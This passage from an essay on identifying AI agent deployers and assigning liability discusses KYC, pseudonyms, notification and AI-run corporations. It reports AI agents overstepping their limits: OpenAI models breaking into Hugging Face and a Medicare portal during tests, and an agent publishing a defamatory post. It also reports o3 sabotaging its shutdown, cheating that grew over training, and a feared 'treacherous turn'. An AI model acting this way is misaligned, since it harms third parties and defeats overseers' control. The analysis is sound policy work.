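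Otsuka and colleagues found no single standard that covers an agent's whole life, from registration to accountability for what it does. The gaps are widest when one agent hands work to another, which hands it on again. OAuth, a common standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf in another, handles one such step well but cannot check a chain of them. Companies mostly issue agent identifiers in their own formats, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes of the schemes sold as "know-your-agent", and a small forum would have to recognise every format.

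Discussion of how to identify AI agents was still at an early stage at the end of 2026. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that several groups took up the topic at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Afterward, she asked why people want to identify agents and what doing so would mean for the people behind them.

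### Attributing the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how hard attribution can be, even for two technically strong companies that both want to solve it. On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reconstructed a timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events. This established the first link in the chain but not the second, because the company did not know which model was behind the agents, or even whether a provider hosted the model or the attacker was running an open-weight one.

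The next day OpenAI got in touch, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. According to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool alerted the company on July 19 to unusual activity on its own systems, which it linked to a test of its models' hacking skills. Nothing at that point suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in to its systems. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI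 computer. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had been responsible for the break-in, during an internal test.

The companies linked their evidence by matching credentials, a computer's name and an account that appeared in both investigations. KYC did not help, because there was no customer. Chocron and colleagues' search might have shortened the week between the end of the intrusion on July 13 and the discovery on July 20. But OpenAI would have had to include its internal tests, because searching only customers' sessions would have found nothing.

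The outside account belonged to a customer of the other company, and the agents were using it with login details that had been exposed on the internet. An investigator who traced the activity to that account and asked for its owner's verified identity would have got the real name of a bystander.

### Who was behind it, and what caused it

By July 21 everybody knew whose agents had done it, but that did not explain why they had done it. To find out, OpenAI reviewed records of its models' reasoning and actions in millions of training and testing runs. It blamed a combination of impossible tasks in the test, models that persisted for a long time, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. It also found that forms of cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

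OpenAI then created a test of how readily a model would break into infrastructure during such an evaluation. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is useful evidence about the cause. Producing it required records of which model had acted, how OpenAI had trained it, what task it had received and which safeguards were running, and knowing a user's name would not have helped.

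A trace to the garden furniture shop would also leave misuse, carelessness and misalignment as possible causes. A stranger might also have planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. In that case, Chocron and colleagues note, the deployer's account remains responsible for the session, but the outside attacker is the immediate cause. The session log may be enough to identify the cause if it contains the instructions. If it doesn't, a pattern across many incidents can help identify it.

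Suppose a provider learns of twenty similar cases of harassment by agents running on the same model. It would naturally suspect the owner's instructions or set-up if all twenty agents belonged to one owner, and the model if they belonged to twenty unrelated owners. The second pattern would help clear the shop owner, so she may benefit if the provider keeps good records.

The provider also has to consider how many agents each owner runs. If the model is to blame and all agents are equally prone to misbehave, an owner who runs 1% of them should account for about 0.2 of the twenty incidents, so tracing all twenty to her would be strong evidence against her. An owner who runs 60% should account for about twelve, so tracing twelve to her would be no evidence against her.

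Twenty owners may also seem unrelated when they have all bought the same sales agent from one software firm, whose instructions are at fault. And a single owner may have a legitimate but unusual task that exposes a flaw in the model nobody else has encountered. Chan and colleagues suggest recording incidents at several levels, including the instance, the user, the system and groups of instances that share something, such as harmful instructions. A provider with such records could check whether the incidents are linked to the owner, the product or the model. It could also give the model the same task under another owner's set-up and see whether the behaviour recurs.

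### Names or pseudonyms

For this sorting, the provider only needs to know that incidents 3 and 17 involved the same shop owner, not the owner's name. A pseudonym, such as a random number permanently assigned to each customer, would be enough.

However, each person has to have only one pseudonym. If one malicious owner opened twenty accounts and received twenty pseudonyms, his harassment campaign would look like twenty unrelated incidents. The provider might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model while he continued.

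An identity check is one way to prevent this. A provider could check a passport, confirm that it had not been used before, and issue a number for its investigators to use from then on. OpenAI's rule that each person can verify only one account or organisation has some of this effect. Another possibility is proof of personhood, which Chan and colleagues describe as a way to identify a unique human anonymously. In principle, it would let the analyst compare owners without creating a file of passports that someone could steal.

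A number that only one provider recognises has limited value if its owner uses three providers. The providers could agree on a shared number, but they could then combine what they know about each customer, which is much of what people hope to avoid by using a pseudonym. As a compromise, the providers could keep separate numbers but let an authorised investigator ask whether two of them belong to the same person.

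Some people will still need a name, for instance to bring a lawsuit. The provider or an independent body could hold the names separately and release one only in response to a valid legal request. Engineers studying why a model misbehaves would then work with pseudonyms, and most customers' names would not be released.

### When somebody else is using the account

Neither a name nor a pseudonym identifies the person using an account if someone else opened it. In March 2026 attackers stole an access key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) reports that the attackers used the key for three weeks and spent about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models.

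METR explains why it took so long to notice. Its staff were used to running very large evaluations and seeing odd errors during them. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting the provider's limits. The model's developer had donated the credits, so no alarming bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

If the attackers had used the key to run a harmful agent, the provider could have traced the harm to the right session and account, and from there to a real, reputable organisation that had nothing to do with it.

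The last figure in the chain therefore combines the chance that the name on the account is genuine with the chance that the account's owner was in control. Suppose the owner is in control in 90% of the cases that get this far. Without the identity check, the trace then leads to the right person 19% of the time and to an innocent account holder about 2% of the time. With the check, the figures are 37% and 4%. The check roughly doubles both correct identifications and wrong accusations. Wrong accusations rise because a stolen account is now more likely to have a real person's name on it.

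Better control of keys would help. METR has added spending alerts where it can, set up monitoring for unusual use and made its credentials expire sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that cloud platforms tie an agent's credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

In the ordinary case, where an innocent user's own agent misbehaves, theft is a smaller problem because the agent runs on her account and the trace leads to the right shop. Theft becomes a serious problem again if the agent starts using other people's credentials, as OpenAI's models did in July. The forum posts might then lead to a stranger's account, verified with that stranger's passport, while the shop owner's record is held by a provider that nobody has thought to ask.

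## Reaching the deployer in time to stop the agent

Suppose the search works, and the provider now knows which account the garden furniture shop's agent runs on. The agent is still posting on the forum and sending the former customer a dozen messages a day. If it runs for four more days, he will get another 48 messages, whoever turns out to be at fault.

The delay between the first harmful act and the end of the harm has four parts:

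time to stop = time to notice + time to trace + time to reach someone who can act + time that person takes to act.

Once the provider has found the account, an identity record can shorten only the third part. Sometimes the provider can skip that part by acting on the account itself.

### What the provider needs for each step

| Step | What it requires | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | An account number | The provider has the session logs, but the deployer has the agent's settings, stored notes and outbox |
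| Suspend the account | An account number | The agent may be able to switch to another model |
| Withdraw passwords and payment methods | An account number for keys the provider issued; a working contact for the rest | Other companies issued the email password and the bank card |
| Warn the deployer | A working contact | The deployer may be asleep, on holiday or unwilling to help |
| Notify victims | The victims' own details, which are often in the session log | The provider may not recognise every victim |

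None of these steps requires a verified name. The shop owner's passport proves who she is, but it doesn't list her phone number. The provider could warn her without knowing her name if it had an email address that she reads. Her name becomes useful when her contact details are out of date, because someone can then use it to find her through a company register or by calling the shop.

The provider doesn't yet know whether the owner is malicious, but it loses little in either case if it saves the logs and pauses the agent before calling her. If it warns her first and she ordered the harassment, she can delete the agent's settings and open an account elsewhere.

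Pausing an agent can also do damage. A shop can manage without sales emails for an afternoon, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's prescription records might leave some patients with no record at all. The provider may also have the wrong account, since some searches produce false matches. In either case it would be better to ask the deployer first, which makes a current telephone number more valuable. A note of what the customer uses the agent for would help the provider decide whether it is safe to wait for an answer.

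If the shop owner bought her agent from a software firm, the provider may have records only of the firm. The firm has to work out which customer is responsible and contact her, and it may be closed for the weekend. The provider could reduce this delay by requiring firms that resell its models to keep a contact for each deployer and to answer urgent messages at any hour. The provider wouldn't need to hold the shop owner's details itself.

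### When suspending the account is not enough

An agent consists of a model and a program that passes messages to the model and carries out its commands. The two often run in different places. If the program runs on the shop owner's laptop and the model runs on the provider's computers, suspending the account stops the program from receiving new commands, but any emails it has already scheduled may still go out.

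If the program also holds a key for a second provider, it can switch to a different model within seconds and keep the agent running after the first provider suspends the account. With only an account number, the first provider can do nothing more. The shop owner can stop the agent by closing the program, so reaching her is more useful than another suspension.

If the same laptop runs an open-weight model, there is no model provider to ask. If she rented the computer from a cloud company, that company could switch it off using only an account number. If she owns it, somebody has to find her, and that may require a name or street address. An AI company is least likely to have either in this case, because she never needed an account. Her internet provider might have a record, but rules for AI companies would not have created it.

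### Why innocent deployers are worth contacting

An innocent deployer is the best person to receive a warning, because she wants the harm to stop and can do more about it than the provider. She can close the program, change the email password, cancel the bank card and say who else was on the customer list. A malicious deployer could do the same but doesn't want to.

She also has little reason to give false contact details when she signs up. This makes her easier to contact, but it weakens the case for verifying her identity, since the provider would probably have a genuine email address without it. Honest people do mistype addresses or give ones they never read, but a provider can catch most of these problems by sending a code to the address and repeating the test once a year.

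The deployer may not act promptly even if she wants the harm to stop. Owners of hacked websites are in a similar position, since their property is harming strangers without their consent. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Vasek and Moore ran an experiment with websites that were spreading malicious software, sending detailed reports about some, brief reports about others and none about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites in the detailed group were clean, against 13% of those with no report. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief reports had about the same effect as no report.

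In a much larger study, *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), Li, Ho and colleagues also found evidence that contact helps. They followed 760,935 incidents that Google had detected over about a year. When the people running the sites were contacted directly, cleanup was over 50% more likely and infections were at least 62% shorter. The study was observational, so some of the difference may arise because people who register a contact with Google look after their sites better. More than 12% of the sites that recovered were compromised again within 30 days, which suggests that many owners removed the symptoms without fixing the cause.

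The same could happen with the shop. The owner might delete the abusive emails, tell the agent to be polite and switch it back on. The provider would do better to send her extracts from the log and say what to change, rather than just notify her of "unusual activity" on her account. It also shouldn't rely on even a detailed notice alone. In Vasek and Moore's experiment, 38% of the sites with detailed reports were still infected after 16 days. An agent sending a dozen messages a day would send 192 in that time.

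Product recalls give a rougher comparison. Manufacturers of most household goods don't know who bought them and have to rely heavily on public announcements. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission told a workshop in 2017 that about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands had been corrected. Carmakers in the United States must write to the registered owners of recalled cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has estimated that about 75% of those cars get repaired.

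Direct notice can't explain all of that gap. Cars are expensive, the repair is free, and a dealer can mention the recall when the owner comes in for something else. Many people also throw away a faulty toaster without telling anyone, so the 6% understates how many faulty products are out of use. Still, carmakers couldn't send the letters without a register of owners. An AI provider has an advantage over both industries because it can pause the product remotely and ask the customer to read the warning before the product restarts.

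### The Medicare portal breach

All of this assumes that somebody has noticed the harm, and in June 2026 nobody did. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, and had given it research questions to answer from public statistics. One question, according to the company's statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia.

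The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into a website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, called it the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises emails and text messages that the government released in November.

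- June 19: At around 4 to 5am in eastern Australia, the agent fails to get non-public data from another government body and turns to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It gets in and retrieves public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later gives the date as June 18, which it still was in California.
- August 12: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach. It found the activity in a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which the company had begun after the Hugging Face intrusion.
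- September 10: At 2.42am OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public.
- September 11: At 2.12pm, almost 36 hours later, the agency's cybersecurity team finds the email during a daily sweep of the inbox.
- September 15: The team confirms that the vulnerability is real. The agency reports it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on the same day, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.
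- September 19: Nine days after the email, word has reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- September 22: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.
- September 24: Albanese makes the breach public.

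OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency. For up to 54 of those days, the company did not know what its model had done, and for the other 29 it knew and was still investigating. OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

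An identity record could not have shortened either period, because the agent was OpenAI's own. A record also would not have helped after September 10, because the email came from the company responsible and offered a briefing.

Better monitoring could have saved most of the 54 days. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It has also cut off live internet access in these research environments, so models now get web pages from stored copies. The break-in seems to have taken about an hour, so even an immediate call to Canberra would probably have come too late. Stopping the agent would have required a person or system monitoring it as it worked.

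Outside deployers have the same problem. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI companies can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring. The owner of a garden furniture shop is unlikely to do better than OpenAI. Her provider may have to notice the trouble and warn her before she can act.

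The 29-day delay is different, because OpenAI only had to tell the agency what it already knew. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI had better channels. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. But Services Australia had set up the mailbox for reports of security problems, and checked it only once a day.

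Waiting for a full account did not produce an accurate one either. The September 10 email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the text that Gibson quotes. Anyone at Services Australia who relied on the email would have had less reason to change the agency's passwords, which is one of the first things a victim should do after a break-in.

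OpenAI also had to decide which victims to notify. Its models had accessed three other Australian websites in June, including one run by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI judged the activity on that site not serious enough to disclose because it "seemed consistent with public access", although agents had also tried and failed to get around the site's access controls. A victim in that position may never learn that anything happened, however good the identity records are.

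The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* and called the initial timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements, which work well for malicious cyber activity but were not designed to identify and handle this new kind of incident. It recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including cases of misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations.

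Under a hypothetical three-day deadline for notifying victims, Services Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach by August 15, about 26 days earlier than it did. KYC rules do not impose a duty to contact victims. In this case, a list of emergency contacts at government agencies would have been more useful than a list of OpenAI's users.

### An agent whose operator nobody could find

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh had no way to reach the outside deployer of an AI agent that attacked him in a blog post. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. An account called crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh saw that an AI had written the change and rejected it. The agent replied with a link to its blog post, which accused him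 of prejudice, as Willison described at the time.

The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had gone through Shambaugh's earlier contributions and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy and selfishness. Afterwards it was still active on GitHub, and nobody had claimed responsibility. Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* recounts that the story spread around the world and that some coverage made matters worse by attributing AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh.

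The operator came forward in the middle of the month but stayed anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the operator's explanation that the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before the agent published it. If that is true, the operator was an innocent user when the post appeared, but this is hard to check without the session logs.

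The agent ran through OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the operator's own files). It had its own accounts, and the operator rotated between several models from different companies. This setup protects the operator's data but makes the agent harder to stop from outside. If a model provider had suspended the operator's account, the agent would have lost one of several models. GitHub could have blocked crabby-rathbun without knowing who was behind it, but the agent would have kept its other accounts. The operator could have shut down the whole machine.

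It is unclear how the agent eventually stopped, or whether the operator would have stopped it sooner if asked. An operator who saw the news coverage and left the agent running would no longer have been innocent. Someone who regrets the harm may still keep quiet for fear of publicity or a lawsuit, which weakens the argument that innocent deployers will cooperate.

A private channel might overcome some of that reluctance. GitHub or a model provider could forward a complaint to the address on the account and pause the agent until somebody replied. Shambaugh could then have asked the operator to switch the agent off without learning who the operator was.

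## Making deployers answer for harm they did not intend

The operator of the agent that wrote a post attacking Scott Shambaugh stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to sue. If he had known the operator's name, he might have had a case even if the agent wrote the post without the operator's knowledge. People often have to pay for harm they did not intend, as when a builder accidentally drops a brick on a parked car and has to replace the windscreen.

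Liability makes identity records useful even when the customer is not malicious. A deployer who expects to pay for harm her agent causes has a reason to watch it.

### Liability without bad intent

The most familiar ground is negligence, failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill summarised the state's existing rule, under which people answer for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". The shop owner who typed "do whatever it takes" and went on holiday would struggle under this rule. The owner who set a limit of two emails per customer and banned phone calls has a much better defence, unless a court decides that an ordinary shopkeeper would also have checked the outbox. Nobody can be sure yet what ordinary care in using an AI agent involves.

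The American judge Learned Hand set out one test for negligence in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose. Under his test, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Strict liability goes further, because the defendant pays for the harm even if she was careful. Courts have long applied it to people who use explosives or keep wild animals, and to manufacturers of defective products. If a legislature applied it to everyone who deploys an AI agent, the blameless shop owner would owe the same damages as the careless one.

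The law also generally holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers chose and supervised them well. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite limits to this rule in the United States. The rule does not cover an employee who acts independently in a way that serves none of the employer's purposes, and a California court refused on similar grounds to hold a hospital liable for a sexual assault by one of its staff.

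If courts extended the rule to AI, the kind of misalignment would affect liability. An agent that hounds a former customer for an order is still doing the shop's business, even if the owner forbade that method. But the owner might escape liability if the agent used the shop's bank card to rent computers for a project of its own, because that isn't the shop's business.

The extension is not automatic, since an AI is not a legal person and may not have intentions in the usual sense. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can cope with this. Courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it to defendants, they say, because intent is a tool for allocating blame and managing risk. They would treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to identifiable human principals, which requires someone to be able to tell who the principal is.

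### What care is worth to the deployer

Suppose the garden furniture shop's agent can read customers' card details, and a leak would cost those customers $1,000,000 in total. For $2,000 a year, the owner could buy software that holds back unusual messages until she approves them, which would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.5%. With these invented numbers, the software would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year for $2,000, so under Hand's formula the owner would be negligent if she went without it.

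The owner may still have no financial reason to buy it. Let H be the size of the harm and q the chance that someone identifies her and makes her pay. If she thinks only about money, she will take care when

cost of care < q × (fall in the probability of harm) × H.

If she owns less than H, the most she can lose is what she owns, and that smaller sum takes the place of H.

| Chance of having to pay (q) | What the owner can pay | What care saves her | Does she spend the $2,000? |
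|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | No |
| 0.6 | $1,000,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| 0.6 | $100,000 | $300 | No |
| 1.0 | $100,000 | $500 | No |

An owner who can pay in full will buy the software only if q is above 0.4. In the earlier invented example about tracing, an identity check raised the chance of linking a harmful act to a real name from 22% to 41%. If everyone whom investigators traced had to pay, the software would save her about $1,100 in expected payments without the check and about $2,050 with it, so the check would be just enough to persuade her to buy it. If one victim in ten never sued, the second figure would fall to about $1,850 and she would not buy it.

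Checking a deployer's passport changes what she expects to happen if her AI agent does harm, so she watches it more closely. This gain is real but fragile, and screening could not have produced it. Many deployers would watch their agents closely anyway because they don't want to hurt their customers. Liability matters more for a firm that is cutting costs, or for an owner who doesn't think about the risk until a lawyer mentions it.

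Courts could make up for a low q with larger awards. If only one deployer in five pays, damages of $5,000,000 for a $1,000,000 harm would restore the full incentive, since 0.2 × 0.005 × $5,000,000 is $5,000. But few shop owners have $5,000,000. Better identification achieves some of the same effect by letting courts collect ordinary damages from more of the people who owe them.

The formula describes strict liability exactly. Negligence can give owners a stronger incentive to take care, because an owner who has taken proper care may owe nothing even if a leak happens. If courts made careless owners pay for every leak, including those that care would not have prevented, the software would save the owner $10,000 × q, and she would buy it whenever q was above 0.2. If the court first asks whether the software would have stopped the leak, the saving falls back to the original figure. The agent's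 session log may be the only good evidence on that question.

### Deployers who cannot pay

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" when they have too little money for a court's judgment to matter. The owner with $100,000 has some money to lose, but she would make the same decision even if she were certain that the victims would find her. With q at 0.6, the software would be worth buying only if she had at least about $670,000 in assets. A richer person can put herself in the same position by running the agent through a company that owns very little.

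A deployer may not have enough money to compensate the people her agent harms. One remedy is compulsory insurance. Another is to let victims claim from somebody with more money, such as the firm that sold the deployer the agent or the developer of the model.

Liability also gives deployers a reason to hide. Arbel and colleagues observe that everyone who uses AI agents runs some risk of being sued, so even people who mean no harm would prefer their agents' acts to be hard to trace. That preference grows with the damages they might owe. This is an argument for recording names when customers open their accounts, because most of them expect no trouble then and the provider doesn't have to rely on their honesty after something has gone wrong.

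### When care changes nothing

Now suppose that the software doesn't work on this agent because the agent finds ways to send messages that look ordinary. The chance of a leak stays at 1% whatever the owner does, so the value of care is zero for any q. A verified name would still help the customers, who did nothing to deserve the loss, recover their money from the owner, but it wouldn't make a leak less likely. Arbel and colleagues conclude that holding a person liable in such cases deters nothing and may look performative.

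That goes slightly too far, because the owner can still choose not to use the agent. Suppose it earns her $4,000 a year but causes $10,000 a year in expected harm, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability with q at 0.6, she expects to pay $6,000 a year, so she switches it off. Under negligence, she owes nothing because she has not been careless, so she keeps using it.

Strict liability here reduces harm by reducing use, which, on the friction view, is all that any check on users can do. It is more selective than a queue for passport checks, since the owners who give up are those whose agents cost more than they earn. But an owner can only make this calculation if she has some idea that the risk is 1%. She can't learn that from one shop's experience. A developer with records from thousands of shops could estimate the risk much better.

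### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues describe a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small open-source agents to test nearby access points. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist. The other systems all say they stayed within his instructions, and nobody can account for the agent that approved the connection.

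They argue that the law needs two kinds of identity to deal with such a case. "Thin" identity, which they compare to KYC in banking, ties each act of an AI to a human principal. Without it, a court cannot consider whether anyone was negligent, because it doesn't know whose agent acted. A regulator that licensed agents for medicine or finance would also need it to tell which agents came from a licensed firm.

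Arbel and colleagues consider thin identity necessary but far from sufficient. Some principals will be abroad, dead, penniless or hard to find. A deeper difficulty is that even a careful principal often cannot change what the agent does. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, and watching every step could cost more than the agent saves. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They think it would be absurd if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, which may have been unable to foresee the rampage, and not the employee, who could simply have chosen not to do it. They want the law to be able to act directly on the AI too, for instance by taking away its resources.

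To deter an AI, the law has to target the right one. "Thick" identity is meant to make this possible by sorting AIs into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them does wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to treat the two as one and punish both.

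Nobody knows which of these cases describes seventeen copies of an AI assistant. In experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. If so, deleting one misbehaving copy would be a weak threat.

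Their argument also assumes that AIs respond to penalties. They hold that this requires only goal-directed behaviour, not fear or consciousness, and they have put a simulation online in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. The simulation makes the assumption plausible but doesn't settle it, because a model that adjusts to a penalty presented in a simulation may not take the law into account six hours into a task.

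### A company that AIs run

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose the human owners, and changes of ownership would go on the public record.

A shop owner who set up such a company would give a managing AI a secret digital key that let it act for the company. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, allowing one to read the customer list and another to spend up to $100. A bank or email provider would check an agent's credentials against a public registry before dealing with it. Each approved act would leave a signed record linking it to the company and its owner, and that link would supply the thin identity.

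Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's property. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, the A-corp holds both, and a court can confiscate them. Because the A-corp is liable for whatever any AI inside it does, its manager has a strong reason to give wide powers only to AIs that share its goals and to monitor the rest. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that respond to the threat of damages, without anybody having to decide how many AIs are inside.

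The proposal brings back the problem of limited assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owner normally risks only what she has put into the company. If she puts in $100,000, she is in the same position as the owner in the third row of the table, and spending $2,000 on care saves her $300.

They offer several answers. Courts could make the owner pay from her own money if she gave the company too little capital or mixed its funds with hers, and she would remain liable for wrongs she ordered. Businesses might refuse to deal with an A-corp that couldn't cover its debts. And if experience showed that limited liability protected owners too much, legislators could remove it. They accept that a business's power to refuse doesn't help strangers, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the car's owner. The man who received the shop's messages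 didn't choose to deal with its agent either.

A second difficulty is that the threat of a court emptying the company's account may not deter the managing AI. The AI has a lot to lose if it has a long-running goal, but much less if it could achieve its aim in one harmful act. AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop, and an A-corp might supply the resources it was waiting for. Arbel and colleagues reply that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if they do so where courts can see and seize them. They add that other A-corps, which profit from an orderly economy, would have a reason to help stop a rogue one. They don't claim that this would solve alignment by itself, and their argument seems least persuasive for an AI that expects its one act to put it beyond the reach of any court.

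Other critics object to A-corps altogether. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mostly for crime. LoPucki also fears that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. To counter this, Arbel and colleagues would require registration for access to American markets and computing power, and eventually for any AI agent that acts in public. Another worry is that A-corps would gradually shift wealth and power from people to AIs. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could tax the companies and redistribute the money, and that without A-corps much of that wealth might go to a few AI developers.

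Argentina had a version of this argument in 2026, when President Javier Milei proposed a legal category for "non-human corporations". The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personality would also give AI agents access to financial, economic and political systems (La Nación, *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*, 2026). Milei maintained that a legal framework would make such companies easier to regulate (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). In a reply published by his office, the Presidencia de la Nación, he wrote that an AI company would be subject to the law exactly as a conventional one is.

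Unlike the A-corp, the bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress makes human shareholders optional, which is the most important difference for identity. The bill still requires a human to answer for the company's debts, as The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) pointed out. Without such a person, thin identity would lead only to the company and not to a human.

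Some also fear that people will hide behind an AI that the law treats as responsible. The legal scholar Antonia Waltermann calls this a misconception. Holding the AI responsible need not absolve anyone else, just as a court can hold both a murderous employee and a negligent employer liable. However, legislators would have to write the rules so that people remain liable too, and a limit on the owner's liability would partly shield the owner.

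### The user as scapegoat

A verified name can make an innocent user the easiest person to blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped, and it started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, so the correct move set off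 the alarm. The official report listed several causes, including training and the design of the feedback, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. She adds that an autopilot counts as working properly for certification if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over.

An AI agent that asks its user to approve every plan could put her in a similar position. After three hundred requests, she may click "yes" without reading. If the next plan includes the harassment, the log will contain her approval.

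Elish's other cases include the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but left open the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, which paid a settlement to members of the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, though she thinks public blame can influence liability.

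Holding the wrong party liable also removes the financial incentive for the party who could prevent the harm. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same sales agent, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The developer could halve that chance by retraining the model for $10,000,000, which would prevent $50,000,000 of expected harm a year. If the shop owners pay for all the harm, retraining saves the developer nothing in damages. If the developer has to pay in 60% of cases, retraining saves it an expected $30,000,000 a year, three times the cost.

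The market might correct some of this. Shop owners who expect to be sued could choose a safer model or insist that the developer cover their losses. A supermarket chain with a legal department may well do either. The owner of a single shop probably can't compare the accident rates of rival models, and if she has only $100,000 to lose, she has less reason to try.

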